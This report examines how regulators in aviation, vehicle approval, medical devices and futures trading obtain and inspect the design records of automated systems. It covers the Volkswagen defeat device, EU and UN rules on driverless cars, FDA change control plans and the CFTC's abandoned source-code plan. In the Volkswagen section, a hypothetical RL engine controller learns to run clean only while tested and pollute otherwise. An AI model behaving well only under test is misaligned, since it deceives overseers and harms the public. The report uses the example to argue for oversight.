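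The FAA took about five years to certify the MAX, whereas the Nashville speed-limit project had been through 16 software releases by December 2024. An office with 24 engineers could not reread a full safety file for each release of every system it oversees. The authority could reduce this work by approving planned changes in advance, as the US medical regulator does. It could also keep a fixed set of tests and have the developer run them on every version, whether or not the developer thinks anything important has changed.

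Such tests could also have helped with the MAX. Boeing designed no test of how pilots would cope with MCAS, because nobody had marked it as needing one. If the FAA had required every version to be tested in a simulated low-speed flight with a false sensor reading and an unwarned crew, Revision D would probably have produced a very different result from Revision C.

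## Vehicle approval in Europe after the diesel scandal

A fixed set of tests protects people only if a product behaves the same way outside them, and Volkswagen's diesel cars did not. Their engine software detected when a car was in an emissions laboratory and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

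The European Union responded in 2016 by requiring carmakers to describe such functions in a file for the authority that approves the car. European rules on driverless cars now divide a manufacturer's records in a similar way. The manufacturer keeps the most revealing ones, and officials can inspect them.

### How the software recognised a test

In a laboratory emissions test, a car stands on rollers while a driver follows a set pattern of speeds without steering. According to the EPA's notice of violation, dated September 18, 2015, Volkswagen's software detected the test from steering-wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running, and air pressure. If these matched the test, the engine ran on one set of stored values. Otherwise it ran on a second set that made the exhaust treatment less effective. Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat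 Devices"*, reports that nearly half a million cars in the United States had this software.

US rules already required Volkswagen to disclose the switch. An applicant for an emissions certificate had to list every function that changed the emission controls in response to a condition such as speed or temperature, and state what each one sensed and controlled. It also had to justify any function that weakened the controls and explain why the function was not a "defeat device", the illegal kind that weakens them in normal driving. These questions were well chosen, but Volkswagen left the switch out of its answers. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* states that the notice covered model years 2009 to 2015, so the omission lasted seven model years.

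In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, gave the first warning about Volkswagen's diesels after measuring their emissions on the road. They had seen none of the company's files. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that emissions were high in older and newer models, although these used different exhaust-treatment technologies. The measurements did not show why. The EPA and California's regulators demanded an explanation and would not certify the 2016 diesels without one. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a separate calibration meant to run only during certification tests.

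Volkswagen's engineers wrote the switch by hand, and RL had no part in it. But a system tuned to a test could acquire a similar switch without anyone intending it. Suppose that engineers use RL to train an engine controller and can measure pollution only in the laboratory. The reward might be

r = p − w × e × T

where p is engine performance, e is pollution, w is the weight on pollution, and T is 1 during a laboratory test and 0 at all other times. Outside the laboratory, pollution costs nothing. If the controller observes the steering angle, it can score highest by running clean while the steering wheel is still and dirty once it moves. The engineers would have told no lies, and their test results would be excellent.

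Someone who read the specification could notice that the reward does not account for pollution outside the test. The list of observations would also be a clue, since an engine controller has little use for data on where the car is turning.

### The file on emission strategies

In the EU a national authority approves each new type of car before sale. Before 2016, carmakers did not have to declare functions that change the emission controls in particular conditions, known in Europe as auxiliary emission strategies. Makers of lorries and buses already had to declare theirs under *Commission Regulation (EU) No 582/2011* (2011), which required a file in two parts: a formal package that interested parties could ask to see, and an extended package that had to "remain strictly confidential".

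The Commission, the EU's executive, applied the extended package to cars in April 2016. In it, the carmaker describes each strategy, what it changes and when it operates. The carmaker must also state which strategies are likely to be active during the official test. Volkswagen could not have done this truthfully without revealing its switch. The package also gives the reasons for each change and any effect on emissions in real driving, according to *European Commission legal analysis on the obligation to disclose to the public*, a page by the environmental-law charity ClientEarth. An authority can use this information to judge whether a strategy is an illegal defeat device.

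These documentation requirements are close to what the United States had required when Volkswagen deceived it. A company prepared to hide a switch would leave it out of a European file too. The package is probably more useful against doubtful functions that a company thinks it can defend, and if something is missing, the authority has a clear violation to punish. The same series of regulations also introduced emissions tests on real roads, and a 2018 law let the Commission test cars itself and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle.

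The EU has changed its rules on who keeps the extended package. At first, an authority could leave it with the carmaker. On May 3, 2018, member states backed wording that requires the authority to date the package and keep it for at least ten years after approval, according to the European Commission's *Note on Access to Information on Emissions*. That requirement is part of *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1151* (2020), the main testing rules for car emissions. For the next standard, Euro 7, a draft annex from the European Commission again let authorities leave the package with the manufacturer. The final rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1706* (2025), followed in July 2025. If they kept the draft's wording, an official who wants to compare two versions of a strategy may have to visit the carmaker.

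#### Whether the public can read it

The 2018 wording also removed the confidentiality clause. Some member states feared that carmakers' secrets would leak, or that one country would release what another withheld. The European Commission answered that automatically refusing disclosure could breach the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives everyone a right to environmental information. EU law under that treaty does not let an authority cite commercial secrecy to withhold information on emissions into the environment.

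But the Commission decided that the package falls outside this rule, because it describes how the controls work and not what the vehicle emits. An authority may therefore refuse a request after weighing the public interest in that case. The distinction is not entirely convincing, because a page that states a strategy's effect on real-world emissions does describe what the vehicle emits. An authority could release that page while withholding the control logic. People who want to know how a driverless car behaves near a fire engine have a weaker claim, since the Convention concerns the environment and not crashes.

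#### How authorities have used such information

No authority appears to have published a review of how it uses the extended packages, so it is hard to say how many doubtful strategies authorities have found through them. A related case shows that an authority can know the important fact and still make the wrong decision. In 2016 Germany's vehicle authority approved a software update meant to repair Volkswagen's diesels. The authority knew that the update still cut back one of the emission controls outside a temperature range, but considered this lawful. In July 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a control which works fully only between 15 and 33 °C is a defeat device, and that a carmaker cannot justify a defeat device that would operate for most of the year. The update was for cars already on the road, so the case does not test the package itself.

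### The same division for automated driving

Since 2021, UN Regulation 157 has governed systems that keep a car in its motorway lane while the driver does something else. It requires the manufacturer to supply a formal documentation package and to keep its confidential safety analysis available for officials to inspect. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* covers fully automated vehicles.

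| Part of the file | Main contents | Who keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Information document | Brief entries on functions, sensors, safety concept and test results | The authority, as part of the approval |
| Formal documentation package | Operating limits, inputs and outputs, software outline, safety measures | The authority, until at least 10 years after production ends |
| Confidential analysis | Hazard analysis, test plans and full results, how the system makes decisions | The manufacturer, until 10 years after production ends |

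The last part is "retained by the manufacturer, but made open for inspection", for example at its engineering offices. The formal package describes how the car is supposed to stay safe, but an official has to visit the manufacturer to read what its engineers thought could go wrong and how the car performed in every test.

Officials judge the safety argument through spot checks and run their own tests on a track and in real traffic. They may add situations that are not on the standard list, which matters because some of the thresholds are public. For instance, a car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid a pedestrian in plain view who crosses at no more than 5 km/h. A developer who trained a system on only these cases might produce a car that stops for walkers but reacts late to a child running at 12 km/h.

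The regulation requires the car to log events such as collisions, emergency manoeuvres and failures, along with the software version running at the time. This gives accident investigators information that California's 30-second recording rule does not. The Commission recommends enough storage for about six months. The manufacturer must also write an operating manual with instructions for public authorities on what to do if the system fails, and make it available to "any relevant national authorities". A city fire department would presumably have to get it from a national authority.

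Until this year these rules applied only to small numbers of vehicles, because the EU limits registrations of each driverless type to 1,500 a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted that limit for cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h and left the documentation rules unchanged.

### Whether the files cover training

The documentation rules for driverless vehicles do not mention a reward function or any other training objective. The EU's AI Act largely leaves vehicles to approval rules like these, so an official who wants the objective would have to rely on one of three broader items:

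- The manufacturer must identify its design methods and show how it arrived at the system's logic. An official could argue that this includes the reward, but a company could answer by naming its software tools.
- It must document its data processing if the vehicle uses "continuous learning algorithms". This seems to mean software that goes on learning in service, so it might not cover a fleet like Waymo's, whose software changes only with each release.
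- It must list every input and describe how each one affects the vehicle's behaviour. This would expose a suspicious steering signal in a simple controller. Nobody could give a full answer for a large neural network that works from camera images.

The omission is odd, because the same regulation sets rules about the vehicle's priorities. The vehicle must put protecting human life first, and it may not weigh lives by personal characteristics or give people outside it lower priority than those inside. An official with access to a hand-written reward function could check the rule about people outside the vehicle by comparing two penalties. That rule would be very hard to check on a test track, since it concerns situations in which someone is bound to be hurt.

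The regulation also suggests a target of no more than one death per ten million hours of operation, although manufacturers may choose another measure. For half-hour trips, that is one death in 20 million trips. Suppose a completed trip scores 100 and staying parked scores 0. By the formula for tolerated risk, (S − I)/(S − C), the penalty for a fatal crash would have to be about two billion points for driving to score worse than staying parked whenever the death rate exceeded the target. If the penalty were much smaller, the official would have a good reason to ask what separate software prevents crashes and how often it intervenes.

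The rules are stronger on simulators. A manufacturer that relies on simulated tests must show that the results match physical ones, and must attach a simulation handbook to its application. If it also trained the system in that simulator, the handbook may show which conditions the system never encountered in training. A company that used different simulators for training and testing would have to describe only the one used for testing.

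### The UN's global rules

In June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulations approved worldwide rules for automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers will need an audited safety management system, credible test environments, and monitoring after release. The vehicles must drive at least as well as a competent human.

There are two sets of rules because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and accept one another's approvals. It is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) gave countries six months from July 30 to object, and unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027. UN News had expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote. Global Technical Regulation 26 is also open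 to countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States. A country that voted for it must consider adopting it but may decide not to.

Like California's permit rules, both sets of rules call for a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that they avoid a single pass mark. The forum's Japanese co-chair said much the same in March, according to GlobalAutoRegs' record of the negotiations, *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This approach makes it harder to tune a vehicle to a known test, but it also makes the quality of the records more important, since approval depends largely on what the manufacturer writes.

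Training objectives do not seem to be a main concern for the drafters. The summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) covers simulated, track and road tests, the safety case and later monitoring, but not how developers train the software. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2025) lists a working paper that clarifies a statement on the use of AI, so the drafters did discuss AI. An authority could still ask for the reward function as evidence for a safety case, and a manufacturer could reply that its test results are evidence enough.

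### Britain's search powers and criminal offences

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* relies more on investigation and punishment. Officials can demand information from a company responsible for a self-driving vehicle and can require people to attend interviews. With a warrant, they can also enter and search the company's premises and seize what they find, so an investigator who doubts that an engineer has shown the whole file could seize it.

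Section 24 makes it an offence to misstate or withhold information relevant to a vehicle's safety. A more serious offence applies if someone dies or is seriously injured. Senior managers can be liable, as can the person the company nominates to answer for its information. The ban on withholding information matters because the worst failures at Volkswagen and Cruise were omissions. The threat of a criminal record may also make managers hesitate to sign an incomplete file.

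So far this is mostly a plan. In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, CMS expects the Act, including its system for authorising vehicles, to be fully in force in the second half of 2027. Ministers have to settle the safety standard first. Lightwood (2026) opened a consultation on ten draft principles in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, and it closed on September 9, 2026. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) says officials will use the final principles to decide whether a vehicle may drive itself on public roads. The government has also asked for evidence on enforcement and incident investigation, but had not yet responded when Simmons & Simmons published *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*.

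Permits for driverless passenger services have been available under Part 5 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 since May 15, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). Before granting a permit, the authority must consult emergency services that the vehicles are likely to affect substantially. A fire chief therefore has a chance to ask questions before the service starts, but the consultation does not give the chief a right to see design records.

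### The merits of inspection in place

The main argument for leaving records with the manufacturer is that fewer copies can leak. An approval authority that held the hazard analyses and test results of every driverless-car company would attract hackers, and its staff might later work for a competitor. Some records are also impractical to hand over. A training simulator may need a large computing cluster, so an official will learn more by asking an engineer to run a scenario than by taking a copy that nobody at the authority can operate.

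Inspecting a record where it is kept, without taking a copy, can also keep it from the public, because an authority cannot release a document it does not have. This protection from disclosure is uncertain for emissions records, since the EU's rules on environmental information also cover documents that someone else holds for an authority.

The most serious weakness is that the authority could not tell whether anyone had altered the material the manufacturer has to keep, because it has nothing to compare it with. If a driverless car kills someone three years after approval, investigators will want to know whether the hazard analysis has changed since the inspection. The authority could fix this at little cost by recording a digital fingerprint of each file at the inspection. A fingerprint is a short code that a program computes from the file's contents and that changes if anyone alters them.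 The code reveals nothing about the contents, so the manufacturer would lose no secrets. The EU's emissions rules similarly require the authority to date the extended package.

Inspection also depends heavily on the inspector. An inspector who visits an engineering office for two days is much less likely than NHTSA's staff, who had Tesla's files, to notice a title like "Radar Saves Us" and understand why it matters. Spot checks make this worse because the inspector has to know in advance where to look, and the EU's list of documents would not lead them to a reward function.

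During the UN negotiations, Switzerland asked whether the requirements on an authority's competence would also bind countries that accept another country's approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom's representative replied that they would bind only the authority that grants the approval. Once Regulation 185 is in force, a car approved on the basis of spot checks by one country's authority could therefore be driven in another country whose officials have never inspected the car's confidential file.

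An authority would do best to combine the two methods. It can inspect the simulator, the training data and the full test archive at the manufacturer's offices. It should keep its own copies of the short records it will need to compare later: the training objectives with their weights, the hard limits, and the change log. For most systems these would fill a few dozen pages, which are fairly easy to store securely.

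## Medical software that changes after approval: the US regulator's method

An authority that keeps its own copies of the short records can see what changed between two versions of a system, but it still has to decide which changes to review before release. An office that reviewed every retraining would soon fall behind. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets a maker describe future changes, and the tests each must pass, in its original application. If the FDA agrees, the maker can release those changes without applying again.

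The FDA calls this document a predetermined change control plan. The agency proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) details what a plan for AI-based software should contain. The FDA's current version (2025) keeps the same three parts. Both are recommendations, so a maker may propose another approach that satisfies the law.

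### What the FDA receives before clearance

The FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most used the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez et al., 2025) counted 168 authorisations in 2024. Of these, 159 used 510(k), with a median review time of 151 days. The other nine were new types of device and used a route called De Novo, with a median of 372 days. High-risk devices need full premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

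The application, a routine filing on every route, describes the device, its intended use, risks and test results. For most AI software, it also covers how the maker trains the model. But under the FDA's 2023 guidance on software, a company whose product is unlikely to kill or seriously injure anyone if it fails can keep the detailed design specification in its own files unless a reviewer asks for it.

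The FDA does not review some software that recommends treatment to health professionals, because Congress excluded it. Among other conditions, the software must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation. A neural network that proposed a dose without giving reasons would probably not qualify.

### The three parts of a plan

The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the changed device must reach. The FDA wants only a limited number of specific changes. The maker should also state how often it expects to update the software and whether a person or the software itself will make the update. It should say whether every device will get the same update, because software that adapts to each hospital could soon exist in hundreds of versions.

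In the modification protocol, the maker explains how it will handle the data, retraining, testing and release for each change. Developers must not have access to the test data while they work on the model. The maker sets the pass marks in advance and commits to recording any change that fails rather than releasing it.

The FDA also asks which parts of the model the maker plans to change, and gives loss functions as one example. A loss function scores a model's errors during ordinary training, so it is the closest counterpart to a reward function. NHTSA's requests to Tesla about its driving software contained no such question. The FDA's question covers only planned changes, so a maker that did not plan to change its loss function could answer without disclosing it.

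The maker should compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. Suppose a plan lets a new version be up to m percentage points less accurate than an older one. If the maker compared each version only with the one before, n updates could lower accuracy by n × m points. With m = 2, ten updates could lower accuracy by 20 points without a single failed test. Comparing each version with the original limits the total loss to m points.

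The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. The whole plan has a title and a version number, and the FDA cites both in its authorisation letter, so an inspector can tell which plan the FDA agreed to. By contrast, the aviation regulator, the FAA, certified the 737 MAX with a safety assessment that covered an outdated version of its software.

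### One device and its first update

Fibresolve, made by the Californian company IMVARIA, reads chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. It is an image classifier, and IMVARIA does not describe any use of RL. The FDA authorised it in 2024 with a plan.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the update that followed. The original version used scans alone. The new one adds a second model that also takes the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and the software uses the original version if this information is missing. The team, which includes company staff, tested both versions on the same 300 patients, none of whom were in the training data.

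The plan allowed sensitivity, the share of true cases that the software detects, to fall by up to 10 percentage points. Sensitivity instead rose from 41.0 to 44.6 per cent, because the updated software detected three more of the 83 patients who had the disease. Specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the software correctly clears, rose from 86.6 to 88.0 per cent. Neither gain is statistically significant, but the update only had to avoid being much worse.

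The company also had to show sensitivity above 30 per cent and specificity above 80 per cent. In principle, a version that detected only 32 per cent of cases would have met both sensitivity limits, although the company could hardly have proved it with so few patients. These margins are design choices, much like the thresholds that NHTSA asked Tesla for after crashes had happened, but the FDA could judge Fibresolve's margins before there was an update to test.

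Using the same patients makes the comparison fair, but doing so repeatedly is risky. Developers who learn from each round of results can end up with software that works better for those 300 people than for new patients. The FDA asks companies how they will prevent this.

### What needs a new application

The FDA illustrates the limits of a plan with hypothetical examples. In one, the maker of skin-lesion software can extend it to smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum specification. The maker must apply to the FDA again to use heat-sensing cameras or to offer the software directly to patients. In another, a maker retrains software that recommends ventilator settings. The plan lists this change, but the maker has to determine correct answers by a different standard from the protocol's, so it must apply again.

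| Change | New application? | Where the evidence goes |
|---|---|---|
| Too minor to affect safety or effectiveness significantly | No | The maker's files |
| In the plan, and made by the plan's method | No | The maker's files, with a summary in any later application |
| In the plan, but made by another method | Very likely | The FDA |
| Significant, and not in the plan | Yes | The FDA |
| A change to the plan itself | Generally yes | The FDA |

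A maker that departs from its plan risks seizure of the product or a court injunction. But the maker decides which row of the table applies. The FDA encourages companies to discuss doubtful cases with it. If a company wrongly decides that it doesn't need to apply to the FDA, the agency may not find out until it inspects.

### What inspectors can read

For every change under a plan, the maker must produce and keep the evidence it would otherwise have sent to the FDA. Officials therefore have to seek out these records instead of receiving them in routine filings.

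The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has strong powers to inspect design records. Section 704 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets its inspectors enter a device maker's premises at reasonable times, and read and copy the records that the quality rules require. These include the design file, with its requirements, reviews, test results and design changes. Since 2022 the FDA has also been able to demand device records before an inspection or instead of one. New quality rules, in effect since February 2, 2026, removed an exception that let makers withhold internal audit reports and management reviews.

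The method's main weakness is that the evidence for a faulty update could go unread for years, because the FDA schedules inspections by risk and most AI devices are in the middle of its three risk classes.

Bad findings can count against a later plan. For a high-risk device, the FDA must refuse the plan if the maker's methods or facilities break the quality rules. For a 510(k) device, it may refuse only if the violation could seriously endanger health. FDA Law Blog (2025) raises the question of whether poor findings on design controls will lead to refusals in practice.

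### Reinforcement learning and drug doses

No authorised device appears to be publicly documented as using reinforcement learning, but this is weak evidence that none does. The FDA's public list of AI devices does not give the training method, and Almarie and colleagues sorted devices by specialty, country and approval route rather than training method.

*AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI, notes that makers generally lock their models after authorisation, so most devices do not keep learning in use. The FDA will consider plans for software that updates itself, and it suggests that makers set boundaries for such updates. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) describes change control plans as the key to approving systems that keep changing.

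The iLet insulin pump, which the FDA cleared in 2023, is a partial exception. It starts with only the user's weight and continually adapts its doses to that person. But the rule for adapting them stays the same, so the FDA could assess it in advance. The agency did not describe the pump as RL.

A research system for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows what a plan for RL would need. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes the system, which was trained on the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions. Every four hours it recommends one of five levels of intravenous fluid and one of five levels of a drug that raises blood pressure. The reward is 100 points if the patient survives for 90 days and −100 if not.

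If s is the probability of survival, the average score before discounting is

100s − 100(1 − s) = 200s − 100

Only survival counts toward the score, so a dose that raised survival by a tenth of a percentage point would rate higher even if it left many more survivors on dialysis.

A plan would therefore have to state the reward and whether retraining may alter it. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four dosing hazards, changed the reward to discourage them and retrained the system. On recorded data, the new version was safer and performed no worse. A company that wanted to make such a change without a new application would probably have to include the new penalties and their tests in its plan from the start.

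One of the system's dose levels is zero, and each of the others covers a quarter of the non-zero doses in the training data. If a maker retrained the system at a hospital that gives larger doses, the top level would rise even though nobody had edited a limit. A plan should therefore state the maximum dose in absolute units, such as millilitres of fluid in four hours, and put it in separate software that retraining cannot alter.

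Testing would be the hardest part of the plan to specify. A lung scan has the same correct answer whichever version of Fibresolve reads it, so the company can test every version on old scans. Old treatment records show only what happened after the dose the doctor chose, and a new version of a dosing system may recommend a different dose. Researchers can estimate what would have happened, but the estimate is unreliable where doctors rarely gave that dose. Once hospitals follow the system, new records will increasingly reflect its own advice. The plan would have to state which records the maker may use for retraining, and when the maker must run a trial with patients instead of relying on a statistical estimate.

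### Trade secrets and sharing

Section 301(j) of the same Act makes it a crime to reveal a trade secret that the FDA obtained from an application or an inspection. The penalty can be a year in prison. The ban does not apply to disclosure within the FDA's parent department or disclosure to courts in cases under the Act, and it does not allow the FDA to withhold information from Congress.

The FDA defines a trade secret fairly narrowly, as a commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device for making a product. A reward function would probably qualify, because it is a formula that developers use to make the software. A list of conditions under which the software fails probably would not, but the FDA might still treat it as confidential commercial information.

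This distinction affects which other authorities can read a file. The FDA may give confidential commercial information to a state or foreign authority that has the legal power to protect it and promises in writing to do so. Sharing trade secrets generally requires the maker's written consent. However, the FDA can commission state officials, who then have the same access to its records as certain temporary federal employees. Since 2012 it has also been able to share trade secrets from inspections with foreign governments it has certified as able to protect them. A city ambulance service that wanted to know when a device fails would probably do best to ask through its state health department, and to request information about failures rather than trade secrets.

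The public gets a summary. The FDA recommends that it cover the planned changes, the tests, the pass marks and how users will learn of an update, but makers may leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

### How many plans exist, and what the public can see

Most AI devices are authorised without a predetermined change control plan, but studies differ on how many have one. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 per cent. Almarie and colleagues found them for 28 of 168 devices in 2024 alone, or 16.7 per cent.

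*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counted 170 devices of all kinds with plans by April 2026, up from roughly three dozen in an earlier count reported in Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* Of the 170, 34 were AI devices for radiology, and 22 of those dated from 2025. At most 12 could therefore date from 2024, yet Almarie and colleagues found 15 in radiology that year. Poor public records may explain some of the disagreement. The FDA's database and its device summaries conflicted for 9 of the 34, so an outsider cannot always tell whether a device has a plan.

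Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 90 per cent of the 43 plans had a public list of changes, 83 per cent a protocol and 72 per cent an impact assessment. But a public summary can mention a protocol without describing it in much detail. The radiology review gave the summaries an average score of five out of eight for detail. None of them covered continuous monitoring of performance or the amount of drift that would trigger retraining, so a hospital cannot tell from them whether the maker would notice if the software slowly got worse.

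The FDA might not notice a gradual decline either. *AEGIS* points out that makers do not have to report one, so it does not appear in the agency's database of adverse events. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) objects that current guidance does not specify how to measure safety over time, and proposes that regulators set limits on measures such as cumulative regret, the total shortfall from the best decisions available.

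In *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues at the FDA (2026) separate the improvement due to a model's update from the change due to new test data, because a score can also rise when the new patients are easier to diagnose. They also measure how much of its earlier ability the model keeps. So far they have tried this on simulated changes in the patient population, where rapid changes forced a trade-off between learning new patterns and retaining old ones.

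Congress has told the FDA to report whether it needs new powers to monitor AI devices after release. The radiology review proposes the simpler step of requiring standard public reporting of monitoring and retraining triggers before the FDA authorises a plan. Makers could publish a trigger such as a five-point fall in sensitivity without revealing anything about how the model works.

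## The failed US plan to open trading firms' source code to regulators

The FDA can enter a device maker's premises and copy its design file. In 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, proposed giving itself somewhat similar access to trading firms' source code, under a plan called Regulation Automated Trading. Futures are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. Computer programs now place most futures orders. The CFTC abandoned the plan in 2020.

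The plan covered any computer system that decided what, when or how much to trade, so it would have included systems trained with RL. But the dispute was about ordinary source code, the program text that engineers write, so the case is only an analogy for RL.

### Three versions and five votes

| Date | Decision | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| November 24, 2015 | Propose that firms keep source code open to inspection | 3–0 |
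| November 4, 2016 | Propose narrower access that the commissioners must approve | 2–1 |
| June 25, 2020 | Withdraw both proposals | 3–2 |
| June 25, 2020 | Propose general risk principles for exchanges | 4–1 |
| December 8, 2020 | Adopt the risk principles | 4–1 |

The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015) would have required each firm to keep an archive of all the code it used for trading, with a record of who made each material change, when and why. It would also have required firms to document the strategy and design of their software.

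The plan required a firm to keep the archive and, in its most disputed words, "make it available for inspection, in accordance with § 1.31". Section 1.31 is an older rule for ordinary business records, which must be "open to inspection by any representative of the Commission" or of the Justice Department, as National Law Review's *CFTC Issues Sweeping Proposed Rulemaking Regarding Automated Trading* points out. At the time, officials needed a subpoena to see source code, which is a formal legal demand that the recipient can challenge.

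J. Christopher Giancarlo, one of the three commissioners who voted for publication, already had serious doubts. In *Statement of Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo* (2015), he argued that source code differs from a firm's other records because it reveals what the firm will buy or sell in the future, not just what it holds now.

The CFTC narrowed the plan after 54 comment letters and a public round table. Its *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016) explains that the agency had never meant to collect code routinely. In the new version, firms would produce their records in response to a "special call", a demand that the CFTC's market-surveillance staff normally issue on their own authority. For source code, the commissioners would have to approve the call by a vote.

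The new version applied only to firms that traded an average of at least 20,000 contracts a day. The CFTC estimated that there were about 120 of them. Some commenters had feared that the original version would cover thousands of firms. Each firm would have to keep its code, any records of changes and its activity logs for five years. The CFTC estimated that answering one special call would cost a firm $5,844.

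Giancarlo voted against this version and became head of the agency two months later. The plan then stalled until 2020, when a new chairman, Heath Tarbert, put its withdrawal to a vote. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) rejected any rule that would make firms "divulge their source code and other intellectual property absent a subpoena". Commissioner Dan Berkovitz voted against the withdrawal because he thought parts of the plan were worth keeping, though he conceded that others "may have been a bridge too far".

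The replacement, the CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021), requires exchanges to have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, to put risk controls on all electronic orders, and to tell the CFTC about any significant disruption. Tarbert argued that a very detailed rule might "become obsolete overnight", according to FIA's *CFTC finalizes electronic trading principles and bankruptcy reforms*. Commissioner Rostin Behnam, who voted against the principles, doubted that they required exchanges to do anything new. The principles do not give the CFTC access to trading firms' design records, so it still needs a subpoena to get them.

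### Why officials wanted the code

Timothy Massad, the CFTC's chairman in 2015 and 2016, argued that officials had reviewed the records of human traders for years and that nobody should be able to "hide behind their machines". Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, told the CFTC that regulators could not reconstruct a manipulative algorithm from market data alone.

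Three well-known cases suggest that officials did need records from inside firms, but seldom the full code.

After the flash crash of May 6, 2010, staff of the CFTC and of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, took almost five months to publish their findings. One of the main findings was that a large investor's program was selling 75,000 stock-index futures at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. When other traders began passing contracts back and forth, volume rose and the program sold faster. An official who knew that rule would have understood the danger without reading any code.

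The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012. The SEC found that a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, where an obsolete function then sent a stream of unwanted orders. The fault would have been visible in a log of which version each server was running.

The third case is Michael Coscia, a trader. In November 2015, a jury convicted him of placing large orders to move prices while intending to cancel them. His programmer testified that Coscia had asked for software that would act "like a decoy". That request was probably better evidence of intent than anything in the code.

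Investigators solved all three cases with powers they already had, which weakens the claim that they needed a new one. The case that a special call would be faster than a subpoena is not strong either, because each would need a vote of the commissioners (Giancarlo, 2016, *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo*).

The CFTC had a better argument for the special call. Subpoenas are usually used in enforcement investigations, but surveillance staff may want to understand a disruption in which nobody seems to have broken the law. Accident investigators often want to do the same.

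Neither power helps if a firm has deleted the old version of its code, and the two sides largely agreed that firms should keep old versions. The Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds, opposed inspection without a subpoena but supported a duty to preserve code and track material changes. The CFTC could have adopted that duty alone, but it withdrew the whole plan.

### Leaks, hackers and former staff

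Firms were right that regulators lose confidential files. Giancarlo's dissent cites recent breaches at the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. An employee of a third bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, had copied thousands of files to two thumb drives before retiring and could not find the drives when the agency asked for them. Giancarlo added that the CFTC's special calls had led to accidental disclosures.

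Later breaches at regulators strengthened the argument. In 2017 the SEC revealed that hackers had broken into its filing system the year before. It later charged a group with making at least $4.1 million by trading on unpublished company results they had read there. In 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency reported that intruders had read its officials' emails, which included sensitive information about banks.

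None of these breaches is known to have exposed trading code. Massad wrote that the CFTC had obtained source code in the past and kept it confidential. Trading firms have lost code through their own employees. In 2009 a Goldman Sachs programmer, Sergey Aleynikov, uploaded parts of the bank's trading code to an outside server shortly before he left for a start-up.

That case is also relevant to the fear that officials would take secrets to a competitor. Federal employees who disclose trade secrets can go to prison, and the CFTC's ban on disclosure continues after they leave. These penalties might well deter someone from copying a file, but they would do less to stop a former official from passing on an idea they remembered. In *A “Source” of Serious Concern*, written for a group of trading firms, Harts also objected that the CFTC could take code off a firm's premises and show it to outside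 consultants.

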